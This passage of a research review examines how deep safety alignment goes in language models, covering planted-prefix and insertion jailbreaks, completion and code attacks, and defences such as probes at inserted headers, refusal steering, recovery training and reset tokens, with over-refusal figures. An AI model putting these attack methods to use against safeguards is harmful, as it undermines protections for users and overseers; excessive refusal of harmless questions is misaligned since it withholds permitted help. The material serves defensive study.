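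In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for both signals during the answer, using three jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. One gave the model a persona, one reworded the request and one hid it in code. Each weakened the harm signal, the refusal signal or both before the answer began. The harm signal came back once the model was writing the harmful answer, though less strongly when the request was hidden in code.

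For the persona and the reworded request, the refusal signal also returned, but the model continued its answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal came too late to redirect an answer the model had already committed to. Another possible explanation is that the signal has little influence on the next word once an answer has begun, regardless of when it returns.

### Opening a new turn in the middle of an answer

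If refusal depends on the formatting tokens before an answer, inserting those tokens partway through the answer might restore refusal. Zhang and colleagues, who had found that 25 planted tokens were enough to defeat several aligned models, built a defence called Any-Depth Alignment on this idea. It inserts the assistant header partway through the answer. This header normally appears once, between the user's message and the reply.

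The researchers first tested where in the model's internal states harm could be detected. They took 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations, kept up to 500 tokens of each answer, and examined it every 25 tokens. At each point they recorded the model's internal state at the last token it had written and at a header inserted after that token. Linear probes on the header classified more than 99.5% of cases correctly in every model family. Probes on the last written token did clearly worse.

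In Llama-3.1-8B, the header's states for harmful and benign conversations overlapped at the start of the answer but separated as it grew longer, while the states of the last written token became harder to tell apart. Among the inserted tokens, the word "assistant" generally gave the clearest signal, and an ordinary line break gave a weaker one.

At the last written token, the model has to predict the next word of the instructions, whereas at the header it has to choose how to begin a reply. Safety training repeatedly teaches it to choose between helping and refusing at that point. Zhang and colleagues think this is why evidence of harm from the whole conversation gathers at the header. Their explanation fits with shallow alignment, because a model that has learned to refuse only at the start of a turn may refuse if it starts a new one. The probe results show where the signal is, but not how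 training put it there.

The defence has two versions. In the first, called rethinking, the system regularly makes a copy of the unfinished answer, adds a header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues. In the second version, the system computes the model's internal state at the header, applies the probe and stops the answer if the probe detects harm, without having the model write any extra text.

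Gemma-2-9B shows how the methods compare after 500 tokens of a planted harmful answer. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests:

| Method | Share refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0–1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% |
| Inserted header, model writes (rethinking) | 79.2–93.6% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% |
| Inserted header with probe | 99.7–100% |

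The probe version stayed close to 100% in all the open models, even after 2,500 planted tokens. Rethinking doesn't require access to a model's internal states, so the researchers could also test it on Claude Sonnet 4, where it raised refusals to over 95% after 500 tokens. Rethinking worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model, although the probe still detected nearly all of that model's harmful answers. Asking the model a direct question also worked well on Gemma, so a header is not the only way to make a model judge its answer afresh.

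The probe check is fast because it reuses the KV cache. It took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate safety model took nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token answer. Users may still see some harmful text before a check stops the answer, and anyone running an open model can switch the checks off.

Over-refusal also looked low. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Gemma-2-9B refused 14.0% of them without any defence. The checks raised false alarms on 6.2% of the questions with rethinking and 0.4% with the probe. A later re-test of the method found more over-refusal.

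### Restoring a refusal that has faded

That re-test comes from Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, who propose a defence that changes the model's internal states as it reads and writes. They began by tracking the harm and refusal signals through a planted beginning, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an internal state would, on average, affect the model's final states at that position and later ones:

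$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{N}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $N$ is the final layer, from which the model predicts words, so the lens shows which words a state makes more likely. The refusal signal measures how much more likely a state makes words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm signal does the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". For both signals, zero is the average for benign conversations.

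Both signals weakened as the planted text went on, but by the end the refusal signal had fallen to the benign level, while the harm signal was still above it. Chua and colleagues, however, found that the refusal signal recovered during some harmful answers. They studied jailbreak prompts and defined the signal by comparing refusals with harmful answers, so the results don't directly conflict, but "refusal signal" may not mean the same thing in every study.

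J-Anchor restores the refusal signal to a level based on how the model responded to the request before it read the planted text. At the word "assistant" in the header, it measures both signals. If neither is high enough, it leaves the model alone. Otherwise it sets a target:

$$z^{*} = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\ z_{\text{harm}})$$

Suppose the refusal signal at the header is 1.5, the harm signal is 2 and the strength $\rho$ is 3, so the target is 6. If the refusal signal has dropped to 0.5 by the fortieth planted token, J-Anchor adds 5.5 units of the refusal direction to that token's state. It corrects the tokens the model writes itself in the same way, but only when the refusal signal is below 1.5, its level at the header.

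Yang and colleagues tested a short beginning, which promised step-by-step instructions and ended with "1.", and beginnings of 500 tokens written by another model that no longer refused. On 313 harmful requests, the harmful-response rates were:

| Model | Short, no defence | Short, J-Anchor | 500 tokens, no defence | 500 tokens, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
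| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

Any-Depth Alignment also stopped most attacks in these tests. The methods differed more in how often they refused harmless questions from XSTest, and the result depended heavily on which model judged the answers. These are the ranges across the four models:

| Method | Refused, first judge | Refused, second judge |
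|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0–12.0% | 2.8–9.2% |
| J-Anchor | 5.6–16.0% | 5.2–15.6% |
| Inserted header, model writes | 25.6–48.0% | 11.6–20.4% |
| Inserted header with probe | 8.4–60.4% | 3.2–12.8% |

According to both judges, rethinking causes many more refusals of harmless questions than having no defence. The probe did worse than J-Anchor in all four models according to the first judge, but better in all four according to the second. Yang and colleagues had to train their own probes for two of the models because no official ones existed.

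J-Anchor's success seems to depend on the refusal signal in Llama, but may have little to do with it in Gemma 4. When the researchers pushed the models' states in random directions instead, Llama still gave harmful responses 80.5% of the time after 500 planted tokens, while Gemma 4's rate fell to 0.3%. Leaving the harm signal out of the target raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 44.4%. The harm signal therefore helped set the correction, but J-Anchor's formula supplied the link from harm to refusal that the model had failed to make.

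J-Anchor can also fail when the model doesn't register a problem before the answer begins. One test combined an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns with a 500-token beginning to the answer. In 16 of 100 conversations, the signals never rose enough to switch J-Anchor on, and 13 of those 16 ended in a harmful response, compared with one of the other 84.

### The same mistake in the user's message

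Errors of arithmetic and fact offer a useful comparison because researchers can check separately whether a model knows the right answer. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the same error appears in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the model's own answer already says 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. The model then continues, and Tsui measures how often it arrives at the right answer:

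$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that is right 80% of the time when the user makes the error, and 20% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

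Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. None of these words identifies the error, so the models already had what they needed to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets examined, more than half the examples contained no correction words. Data from models that reason at length contained many, and those models had little or no blind spot.

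The errors in the main tests were planted, and many were easy to spot, so a blind spot of 64.5% doesn't mean that models could fix 64.5% of their real mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answer for the rest.

The header may explain part of the blind spot. An assistant header follows an error in the user's message, so the model responds from the start of a new turn, but no header follows an error in its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of starting a new turn. In two models, Tsui calculated the average difference between internal states in the two conditions and shifted the state at the error towards the user-message condition. The models then corrected more of their own errors. With the strongest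 shift, Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote a new assistant header before its correction, which is the same text that Any-Depth Alignment inserts.

"Wait" hardly moved the internal states in that direction, so it must work through a different mechanism. It might also help less with a harmful answer than with a wrong one, because a model prompted to check its facts may find nothing to correct in accurate instructions for something dangerous.

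### When a model takes back its own answer

Models sometimes retract a wrong answer without being prompted to. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, for example by correctly saying where Hillary Clinton was born. They then let the model continue from its wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers to these questions, Qwen2.5-7B 11% and Olmo2-7B 13%. On a second set of questions, about the children of celebrities, the rates were 15%, 3% and 1.5%. The retractions were usually correct.

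To find out why models seldom retracted their wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers on unrelated trivia questions. They call its score the model's belief about its answer. On the new questions, the score was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Just after naming Clinton, a model could be in a state that the probe classified as "correct", even though the model gave her true birthplace when asked directly.

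Steering showed that this state affects whether a model retracts its answer. When the researchers shifted it towards "incorrect" at the last token of the answer, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, and when they shifted it towards "correct", the models retracted almost none. Steering didn't make the models better at identifying wrong answers. In one test with Llama, about half of the answers it retracted after steering were correct.

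Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. On the first set of questions, Llama normally stopped straight after its answer in 74% of cases, which left no room for a retraction. Adding the word "is" after the answer raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57% on this set, but made no real difference on the celebrity questions. When the model continued, it often added details, such as a birthplace, that could conflict with the answer. A harmful answer does continue, but usually with more instructions, which give the model nothing comparable to check against.

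### Does the model use what the probe finds?

One interpretation of these results is that a model partway through a harmful answer has the information it needs to refuse but doesn't use it. A more sceptical interpretation is that probes find information that plays no part in the model's decision.

High probe accuracy can't show whether a model still recognises harm after it has begun to comply. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks that encoded properties they didn't need for their task. A probe could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise in the data. A language model needs to encode the subject of a dangerous text to continue it, such as when it writes the next step in instructions for making explosives. A probe could use the subject to classify most texts correctly, even if the model never used it to judge whether to help.

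In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how far a probe that detects whether statements are true relies on the same information as the model. They broke the internal states of Gemma-2-9B into features and compared the 100 that mattered most to the probe with the 100 that most affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 12 were on both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The probe therefore picked up some information that the model used and much that it hardly used. The same may well be true of a harm probe, though the experiment didn't test one.

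This matters less if the aim is only to stop harmful answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that probes are useful for detection even though they can't show what causes a model's behaviour. The probe version of Any-Depth Alignment can therefore detect harmful answers under either interpretation. But the system, rather than the model, stops the answer, so the method's success is weak evidence that the model could turn back by itself.

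Rethinking is better evidence, because the model writes the refusal itself. The header adds no information about harm, just as "Wait" adds none about arithmetic, so the information must already be in the conversation and the model's parameters. That supports the first interpretation for well-aligned models. But the model may not judge harm until it reaches a point where it has learned to decide whether to help, since the probes did worse on the last written token than on the header. Similarly, Yang and Jia's models could produce the fact that contradicted their answer but hadn't yet done so.

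The sceptical interpretation fits the DeepSeek model better. A probe could detect the harm from the model's internal states almost every time, but a new header did not reliably make the model refuse. The same may be true of the models that Cao and colleagues studied. After further training, those models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests but complied with many of the harmful ones. In these cases, information about the harm is present in the model but only weakly connected to refusal.

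## Can a model be trained to change course in the middle of an answer?

Training might strengthen the weak link between a model's representation of harm and its refusals. Several methods try to do this by leaving the harmful start of an answer in place and teaching the model to write something different after it.

### Joining a refusal to a harmful beginning

Safety training is shallow partly because its examples almost never show a refusal after a harmful start, so Qi and colleagues made "recovery examples" that do. Each one pairs a harmful request with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, followed directly by a refusal. One of their examples answers a request for bomb-making instructions with "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request."

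Half the time they set $k$ to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100, so the model couldn't learn to turn back at only one point. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful start. The harmful tokens $h_{\le k}$ appear only as context, so this term doesn't train the model to write them. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

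Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further in this way. The harmful-response rate after a planted beginning fell sharply:

| Planted tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped when the model wrote its own opening. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for GCG, an attack that appends a tuned string of characters to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks that use unusual randomness settings. Bach and colleagues found a larger drop for GCG, from 51.0% to 1.6%, although their figure for the original model was very uncertain. These results don't show how often the model turned back, because the training may also have made it more likely to refuse at once. Further training on harmful examples can still undo much of the protection.

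### A chance to refuse after every token

Each recovery example contains only one change of course, however long the harmful answer is. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) wanted models to be able to refuse at any point. They found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under six kinds of attack, refused 478 times within its first five tokens and only twice after that.

Their method, decoupled refusal training, has two parts. The first resembles the recovery examples, except that the harmful start can be almost as long as the whole harmful answer. The second trains the model to predict the word "sorry" after every token of the harmful answer:

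$$L = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore provides 200 points at which to train the model to turn back. Training at all of them adds little computation, because a transformer already predicts the next token at every position when it processes a training text.

With ordinary refusal training, Llama-3-70B gave harmful responses to 70.6% of the attacks on average. Decoupled refusal training reduced this to 8.8%. Two of the attacks show what each part of the decoupled training contributed. The completion attack removes the formatting tokens around the user's message and rewrites the request as a statement for the model to continue. The code attack hides the request in an unfinished program, where it emerges only as the model fills in the code.

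| Training | Completion attack | Code attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| With harmful beginnings | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

Training on harmful beginnings alone helped a lot against the completion attack but not against the code attack. The "sorry" training helped against both. The completion attack removes the assistant header, where models seem to have learned to decide whether to help, so the gains against it suggest that they can learn to make the decision elsewhere. DPO, the preference training that compares a good answer with a bad one, used the same harmful answers but didn't help against the code attack, so including harmful answers in the training data was evidently not enough.

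### Rewarding an earlier correction

When a model turns back matters, as well as whether it does. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, first measured how often ten models corrected themselves. They started the models' answers with the first 10 to 80 tokens of harmful ones, sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens each, and asked GPT-4o whether each changed course. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed course 96% of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat 62%, Qwen2-7B 85% and the much larger Qwen2-72B only 18%.

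Llama 3 did far better here than Llama 3.1 did when Bach and colleagues planted the beginnings of its answers. The models aren't identical, but the difference in results may come more from which harmful requests each team chose and how it judged the output.

To train models to change course earlier, Xu and colleagues ranked six answers to each of 50,000 harmful requests. They put an immediate refusal first, then four answers that changed course after roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the harmful text, in that order, and the complete harmful answer last. To make the corrections, they cut off a harmful answer at a punctuation mark, added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide", and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. Human reviewers accepted 98% of a sample.

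Six answers make 15 pairs, so the dataset contains 750,000 comparisons for DPO. Many of the pairs begin with the same harmful text. Suppose two answers share a beginning $s$, after which one continues with a correction $c$ and the other with more harmful text $d$. DPO works on the ratio of their probabilities, which is

$$\frac{P(s)\,P(c \mid s)}{P(s)\,P(d \mid s)} = \frac{P(c \mid s)}{P(d \mid s)}$$

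The shared beginning cancels out, so training affects only what the model writes after it. Ordinary DPO pairs for harmful requests rarely share a beginning like this.

After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected itself 83% of the time, up from 62%, while Qwen2-7B rose only from 85% to 87%. The success rate of the GCG attack fell from 71% to 39% on Llama and from 67% to 46% on Qwen. The success rates of PAIR and AutoDAN, two attacks that use readable prompts, fell by only one or two percentage points. Learning to turn back may help little when a prompt disguises the request well enough that the model treats the whole answer as acceptable.

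### Searching for the hardest place to turn back

An attacker can insert harmful text partway through an answer as well as at the start. In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues described an attack that lets a refusal run for a random number of tokens, then inserts a short harmful passage and has the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B then gave harmful responses more than 75% of the time. In some cases, ten inserted tokens were enough to redirect a refusal that was well under way.

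Their defence, adversarial safety alignment, trains the model on the cases it currently finds hardest. For each harmful request, an inner search inserts the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at 32 random positions in a refusal. It gives each resulting text $\tau$ a score:

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T} \log P_\theta(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) - \max_{c} \frac{1}{|c|} \log P_\theta(c \mid \tau)$$

The first term is the average log probability per token of the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second is the same average for the most likely of four refusal openings $c$, such as "I cannot fulfill". Suppose these averages are −0.5 and −3 at one position, and −1 and −1.5 at another. The scores are 2.5 and 0.5, so the search picks the first position, where the harmful continuation is most likely relative to a refusal. An outer step then trains the model to write the refusal from there. The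 search runs again at each training step, so the chosen positions can change as the model improves.

Lyu and colleagues compared this with further training on ordinary refusals and on recovery examples, which in their version always began with 50 harmful tokens. These are the harmful-response rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Further training | Planted start, 25 tokens | Planted start, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
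|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial safety alignment | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The new method did much better on insertions and about as well on planted starts. It also reduced the success rate of GCG from 34.5% to 2.5%. However, Lyu and colleagues didn't test a version that inserted harmful text at random positions instead of searching for the worst one. That might have worked nearly as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the search was necessary. They also judged responses only by whether a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, which could count harmful responses as safe or safe ones as harmful.

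Gautam, Shah and colleagues used another method in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026). They recorded the probabilities a model gave to each possible first token of its answer to a harmful request, then trained it to give those same probabilities at every position along a planted beginning. This resembles the "sorry" training, but the target is whatever the model would usually say first. They also added a small amount of ordinary refusal training.

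They measured how much a planted beginning raised the model's rate of compliance. On 50 harmful prompts from a dataset they had not used in training, the increase fell from 52 percentage points to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 to zero for Gemma-3-27B. Methods that made the model's internal states for the request match with and without the planted text helped little, and one of them raised Gemma's increase to 80 points. The request comes before the planted text, so its states are the same in both cases and these methods have no difference to remove.

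### How far the ability carries over

Recovery becomes less reliable when the harmful start is longer than those in training. Qi and colleagues trained on starts of up to 100 tokens but tested only up to 40. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on starts of exactly 50 tokens, and its harmful-response rate was 4.2% at that length, 20.6% at 75 tokens and 29.0% at 100. The model seems to have partly learned how long a harmful start is likely to be. Training on starts of random lengths might reduce this problem, but the Gemma model that Zhang and colleagues trained on recovery examples was also unreliable after long starts, refusing only about half the time after 500 planted tokens.

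The skill transfers better between positions. Recovery examples placed the harm only at the start, yet training on them removed well over half of the harmful responses to insertions. Training on insertions protected Llama-2 against planted starts almost as well as training on recovery examples did. It protected Gemma-2-9B somewhat less well, with harmful-response rates of 14% to 29%, compared with 7% to 23% after training on recovery examples. A model that had only memorised where to turn back would not show this much transfer.

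The training carries over to some new kinds of text but not to others. Yuan and colleagues trained only on English examples, but their model also resisted harmful requests in French, Spanish, German and Chinese. To test whether it relied too heavily on the word "sorry", they planted a refusal that went on to offer the answer anyway, and the model remained safe on every request. But training on harmful beginnings alone failed against the code attack, which shows that a model can learn to recover in ordinary prose without learning to do so in a very different kind of text.

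Some training that never uses planted beginnings also helps. Gautam and colleagues found that training Gemma-3-27B against either jailbreak prompts or sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) cut the extra compliance from 52 to 34 percentage points. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a method designed for attacks in the prompt reduced the harmful-response rate after 5 to 25 planted tokens from 49.6% to 21.7%, averaged across five models. With the method, three of the models had rates of 5.5% or below, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. Models like those two may still need training on harmful beginnings.

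### Turning back before or after the harm

The harmful part of a recovery example often breaks off mid-sentence, so a model could learn to react to the sudden change of style as well as to the harm. Tests that also plant a harmful beginning can't rule this out. Jailbreak prompts are a better check because the model writes the harmful beginning itself.

Yuan and colleagues provide the most useful evidence of this kind. With the "sorry" training, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal after the 30th token. The results hardly changed when the researchers also counted any response that included a harmful step as a failure, because in almost every case the model had refused before giving harmful steps. A late refusal therefore doesn't always mean that the model has turned back from a harmful answer. In the code attack, for example, the first lines can be harmless, and the model may stop just before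 the harmful part.

Stopping before the harm is better for the user's safety, because a later correction leaves everything before it on the screen. One of Xu and colleagues' trained models answered a request for insults with "Absolutely, I can help you with that. I cannot fulfill your request." The user gains nothing from the first sentence. However, the same dataset also ranks an answer that corrects itself after four fifths of the instructions above one that gives them all. That preference is reasonable, but a user could still do a great deal with the partial instructions.

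### Refusals of harmless requests

These methods slightly lower scores on general tests of usefulness. In Qi and colleagues' tests on everyday instructions, recovery training reduced Llama-2's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 51.8% to 49.5%. Consistency training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59.4% to 58.6%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B's average helpfulness score fell from 81.9 to 81.4.

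However, that last model wrongly refused 64.0% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, compared with 18.8% after ordinary refusal training. The general tests did not reveal this problem because few of their questions mention anything alarming. A likely cause is that the harmful text in the training data always led to a refusal, so training did little to teach the model to distinguish real danger from alarming words.

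Adding 200 examples from XSTest to the training data lowered wrongful refusals to 18.0% but raised the average success rate of the six attacks from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers used the rest of XSTest for the evaluation, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of harmless questions. Lyu and colleagues reported no results for wrongful refusals, so it is unclear whether training on the worst cases increases them.

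Training can also include beginnings that are too cautious. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for models that reason before answering. It inserts unsafe reasoning after harmful requests and needlessly suspicious reasoning after harmless ones. The model has to override both, so it can't succeed by refusing whenever it changes course.

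## Does deleting the harmful beginning work better than correcting it?

When a model corrects a harmful answer partway through, the harmful beginning stays on the user's screen. Software can remove that text from the screen, but most language models trained to delete their own words still have those words in their context as they continue. For these models, deletion amounts to correcting the answer and hiding the earlier text from the user.

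### A token that starts the answer again

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They trained models to write a reset token when an answer turns unsafe and then start a new answer. In one of their examples, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. The model writes "Sure," followed by the reset token, and then asks the user to explain what they want in a non-violent way.

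When the answer is complete, the software discards everything up to and including the reset token and gives the user the rest. The unsafe start stays in the model's context while the model writes the new answer, and the researchers suggest that its presence may help the model produce a safer one.

The method assumes at most one reset per answer. With one reset, the unsafe start, the reset token and the new answer form a single sequence that a model can learn from with standard training methods. If a model could delete any number of tokens at any time, its output would no longer be a single growing text, and those methods would not obviously apply. The researchers also found that answers to ordinary harmful requests were almost always safe after a reset, so a second reset seemed unnecessary. If a model does reset more than once, the software keeps only the text after the last reset.

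### Teaching a model when to reset

Training has two stages. The first uses harmful requests $x$ that come with both a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe one. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the remaining beginning $u$ to be unsafe. This gives the model some harmful content to react to without making it wait for the whole answer. Training then reduces

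$$L = -\log P_\theta(\text{reset},\, y^{+} \mid x, u) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)$$

The first term has the same form as the one for recovery examples, with a reset token added before the safe answer. The second term trains the model to give the safe answer from the start.

The second stage is preference training with DPO, which uses two kinds of pair:

| Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Unsafe beginning, reset, safe answer | The complete unsafe answer |
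| Safe answer | Beginning of the safe answer, reset, unsafe answer |

The first kind of pair rewards a reset that is needed. The second is meant to discourage needless resets, but its rejected text contains both a needless reset and an unsafe answer, so a model can learn to avoid the unsafe answer without learning much about the reset. The researchers mention a cleaner pair, in which the rejected text resets and then gives another safe answer, but they didn't try it.

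Most of the safety gain came from the second stage. After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of its answers to harmful requests, and 4.8% of its answers were still unsafe. It therefore caught at most about one in 25 of its own unsafe answers. Yet when the researchers planted an unsafe beginning, the same model reset 66.7% of the time. Planted text may be more blatantly harmful than what the model writes itself, so a test that uses only planted text can greatly overstate how often a model catches its own mistakes.

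### How much safer the models became

Zhang and colleagues started from base models and compared their method with ordinary training on the same data. They used 1,033 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. These are the shares of requests that led to an unsafe answer:

| Model and way of choosing tokens | Ordinary training | With reset token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, most likely token each time | 10.8% | 6.1% |
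| Gemma-2-2B, random sampling | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, at least one unsafe answer in ten | over 80% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B, most likely token each time | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, random sampling | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, at least one unsafe answer in ten | 66% | 16% |

The reset token helped most when the model chose its words at random, because random choices produce more bad openings that the model can then discard. Llama Guard 2 also selected the unsafe beginnings for training, so the models may have learned partly to produce answers that this classifier rates as safe.

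Many of the resets must have been needless. With ordinary training, Llama gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of the requests, but the version trained to reset did so on 49.9% of them. Unless the training made unsafe openings far more common, most of those resets abandoned an answer that was already safe. In one example, the model began by declining to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and declined again. Models also sometimes fail to reset when they should. When asked to write a message threatening an actor's career unless she complied with sexual demands, the Llama model wrote the threats without resetting.

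A needless reset wastes time even when the result is safe. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word that wasn't later deleted, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. The researchers could make resets less likely by subtracting a fixed amount from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay at a similar level of safety, but subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

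The models almost never reset on everyday requests. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general usefulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. These tests provide little evidence about harmless questions that sound dangerous, where needless resets seem most likely.

### Resets under attack

The researchers also tested the models against planted beginnings, two established attacks on the prompt, and a new attack designed to prevent resets. The first four columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives how often Llama reset:

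| Attack | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, reset token | Llama, ordinary | Llama, reset token | Llama's resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted beginning | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Designed to prevent resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

Under the AutoDAN attack, Llama reset in 84.5% of cases and gave a harmful answer in 37.0%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least 21.5% of cases. In more than half of the successful attacks, the model abandoned its first attempt and still wrote something harmful. The attack prompt and the unsafe start were both still in its context, so the experiment can't show which one led to the harmful answers.

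The results against planted beginnings are similar to those of recovery training, which brought Llama-2's harmful-response rate below 5%. The models and tests differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that the reset token itself makes a model much better at turning back from a harmful answer. The tests also assume that the attacker can't interfere with the token, but anyone running an open model on their own computer can block it.

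### Replacing only the bad sentence

Starting again makes sense when the request itself is harmful, but it is wasteful when a model adds one offensive comment after pages of good code. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage in such cases.

The model writes a backtrack marker, repeats the bad passage word for word, writes a replace marker and then gives a safe version. After that, it continues the answer. If $v$ is the bad passage and $s$ its replacement, training increases

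$$\log P_\theta(\text{backtrack},\, v,\, \text{replace},\, s,\, \ldots \mid x,\ \text{answer so far})$$

The paper describes this as training the model to edit harmful text without training it to write any. However, the model does learn to produce $v$, although only as a copy after a backtrack marker.

Each kind of violation, such as racism or sexism, can have its own pair of markers, and an operator can make each pair more or less likely to appear. A medical researcher, for example, could switch off the markers for medical advice while keeping the others.

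The researchers created 128,000 training examples by having a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write questions and answers in which some sentences turned harmful, along with corrected versions of those sentences. In one example, an answer about how a good leader operates includes the sentence "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He is" to "They are".

On 100 test answers with harmful text planted partway through, an ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully 52% of the time. Span replacement reduced this to 9%, compared with 45% for a method the paper calls resetting. That comparison is hard to interpret because the paper attributes resetting to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples contain no reset token. The test may instead compare span replacement with learning to refuse partway through an answer. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests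 has had little training in handling the kind of case this test contains, such as a bigoted remark in an answer about public schools.

The markers can also help a model's safety survive further training. Sel and colleagues trained the Gemma model further on 100 harmful examples. When they limited how much this training could change the first few tokens of its answers, as Qi and colleagues had done, the model gave harmful responses to 80.3% of requests with a planted beginning. When they instead limited changes wherever the model was likely to produce a backtrack marker, the rate was 7.7%.

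### Stepping back by a number of tokens

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, reports a serious flaw in the training data for span replacement. The researchers trained a model on this kind of data and tested it on ordinary chat requests. Gemini 2.0 preferred its answers to those of a standard instruction-tuned model in only 28.2% of comparisons. The data had taught the model to give generic, lower-quality answers.

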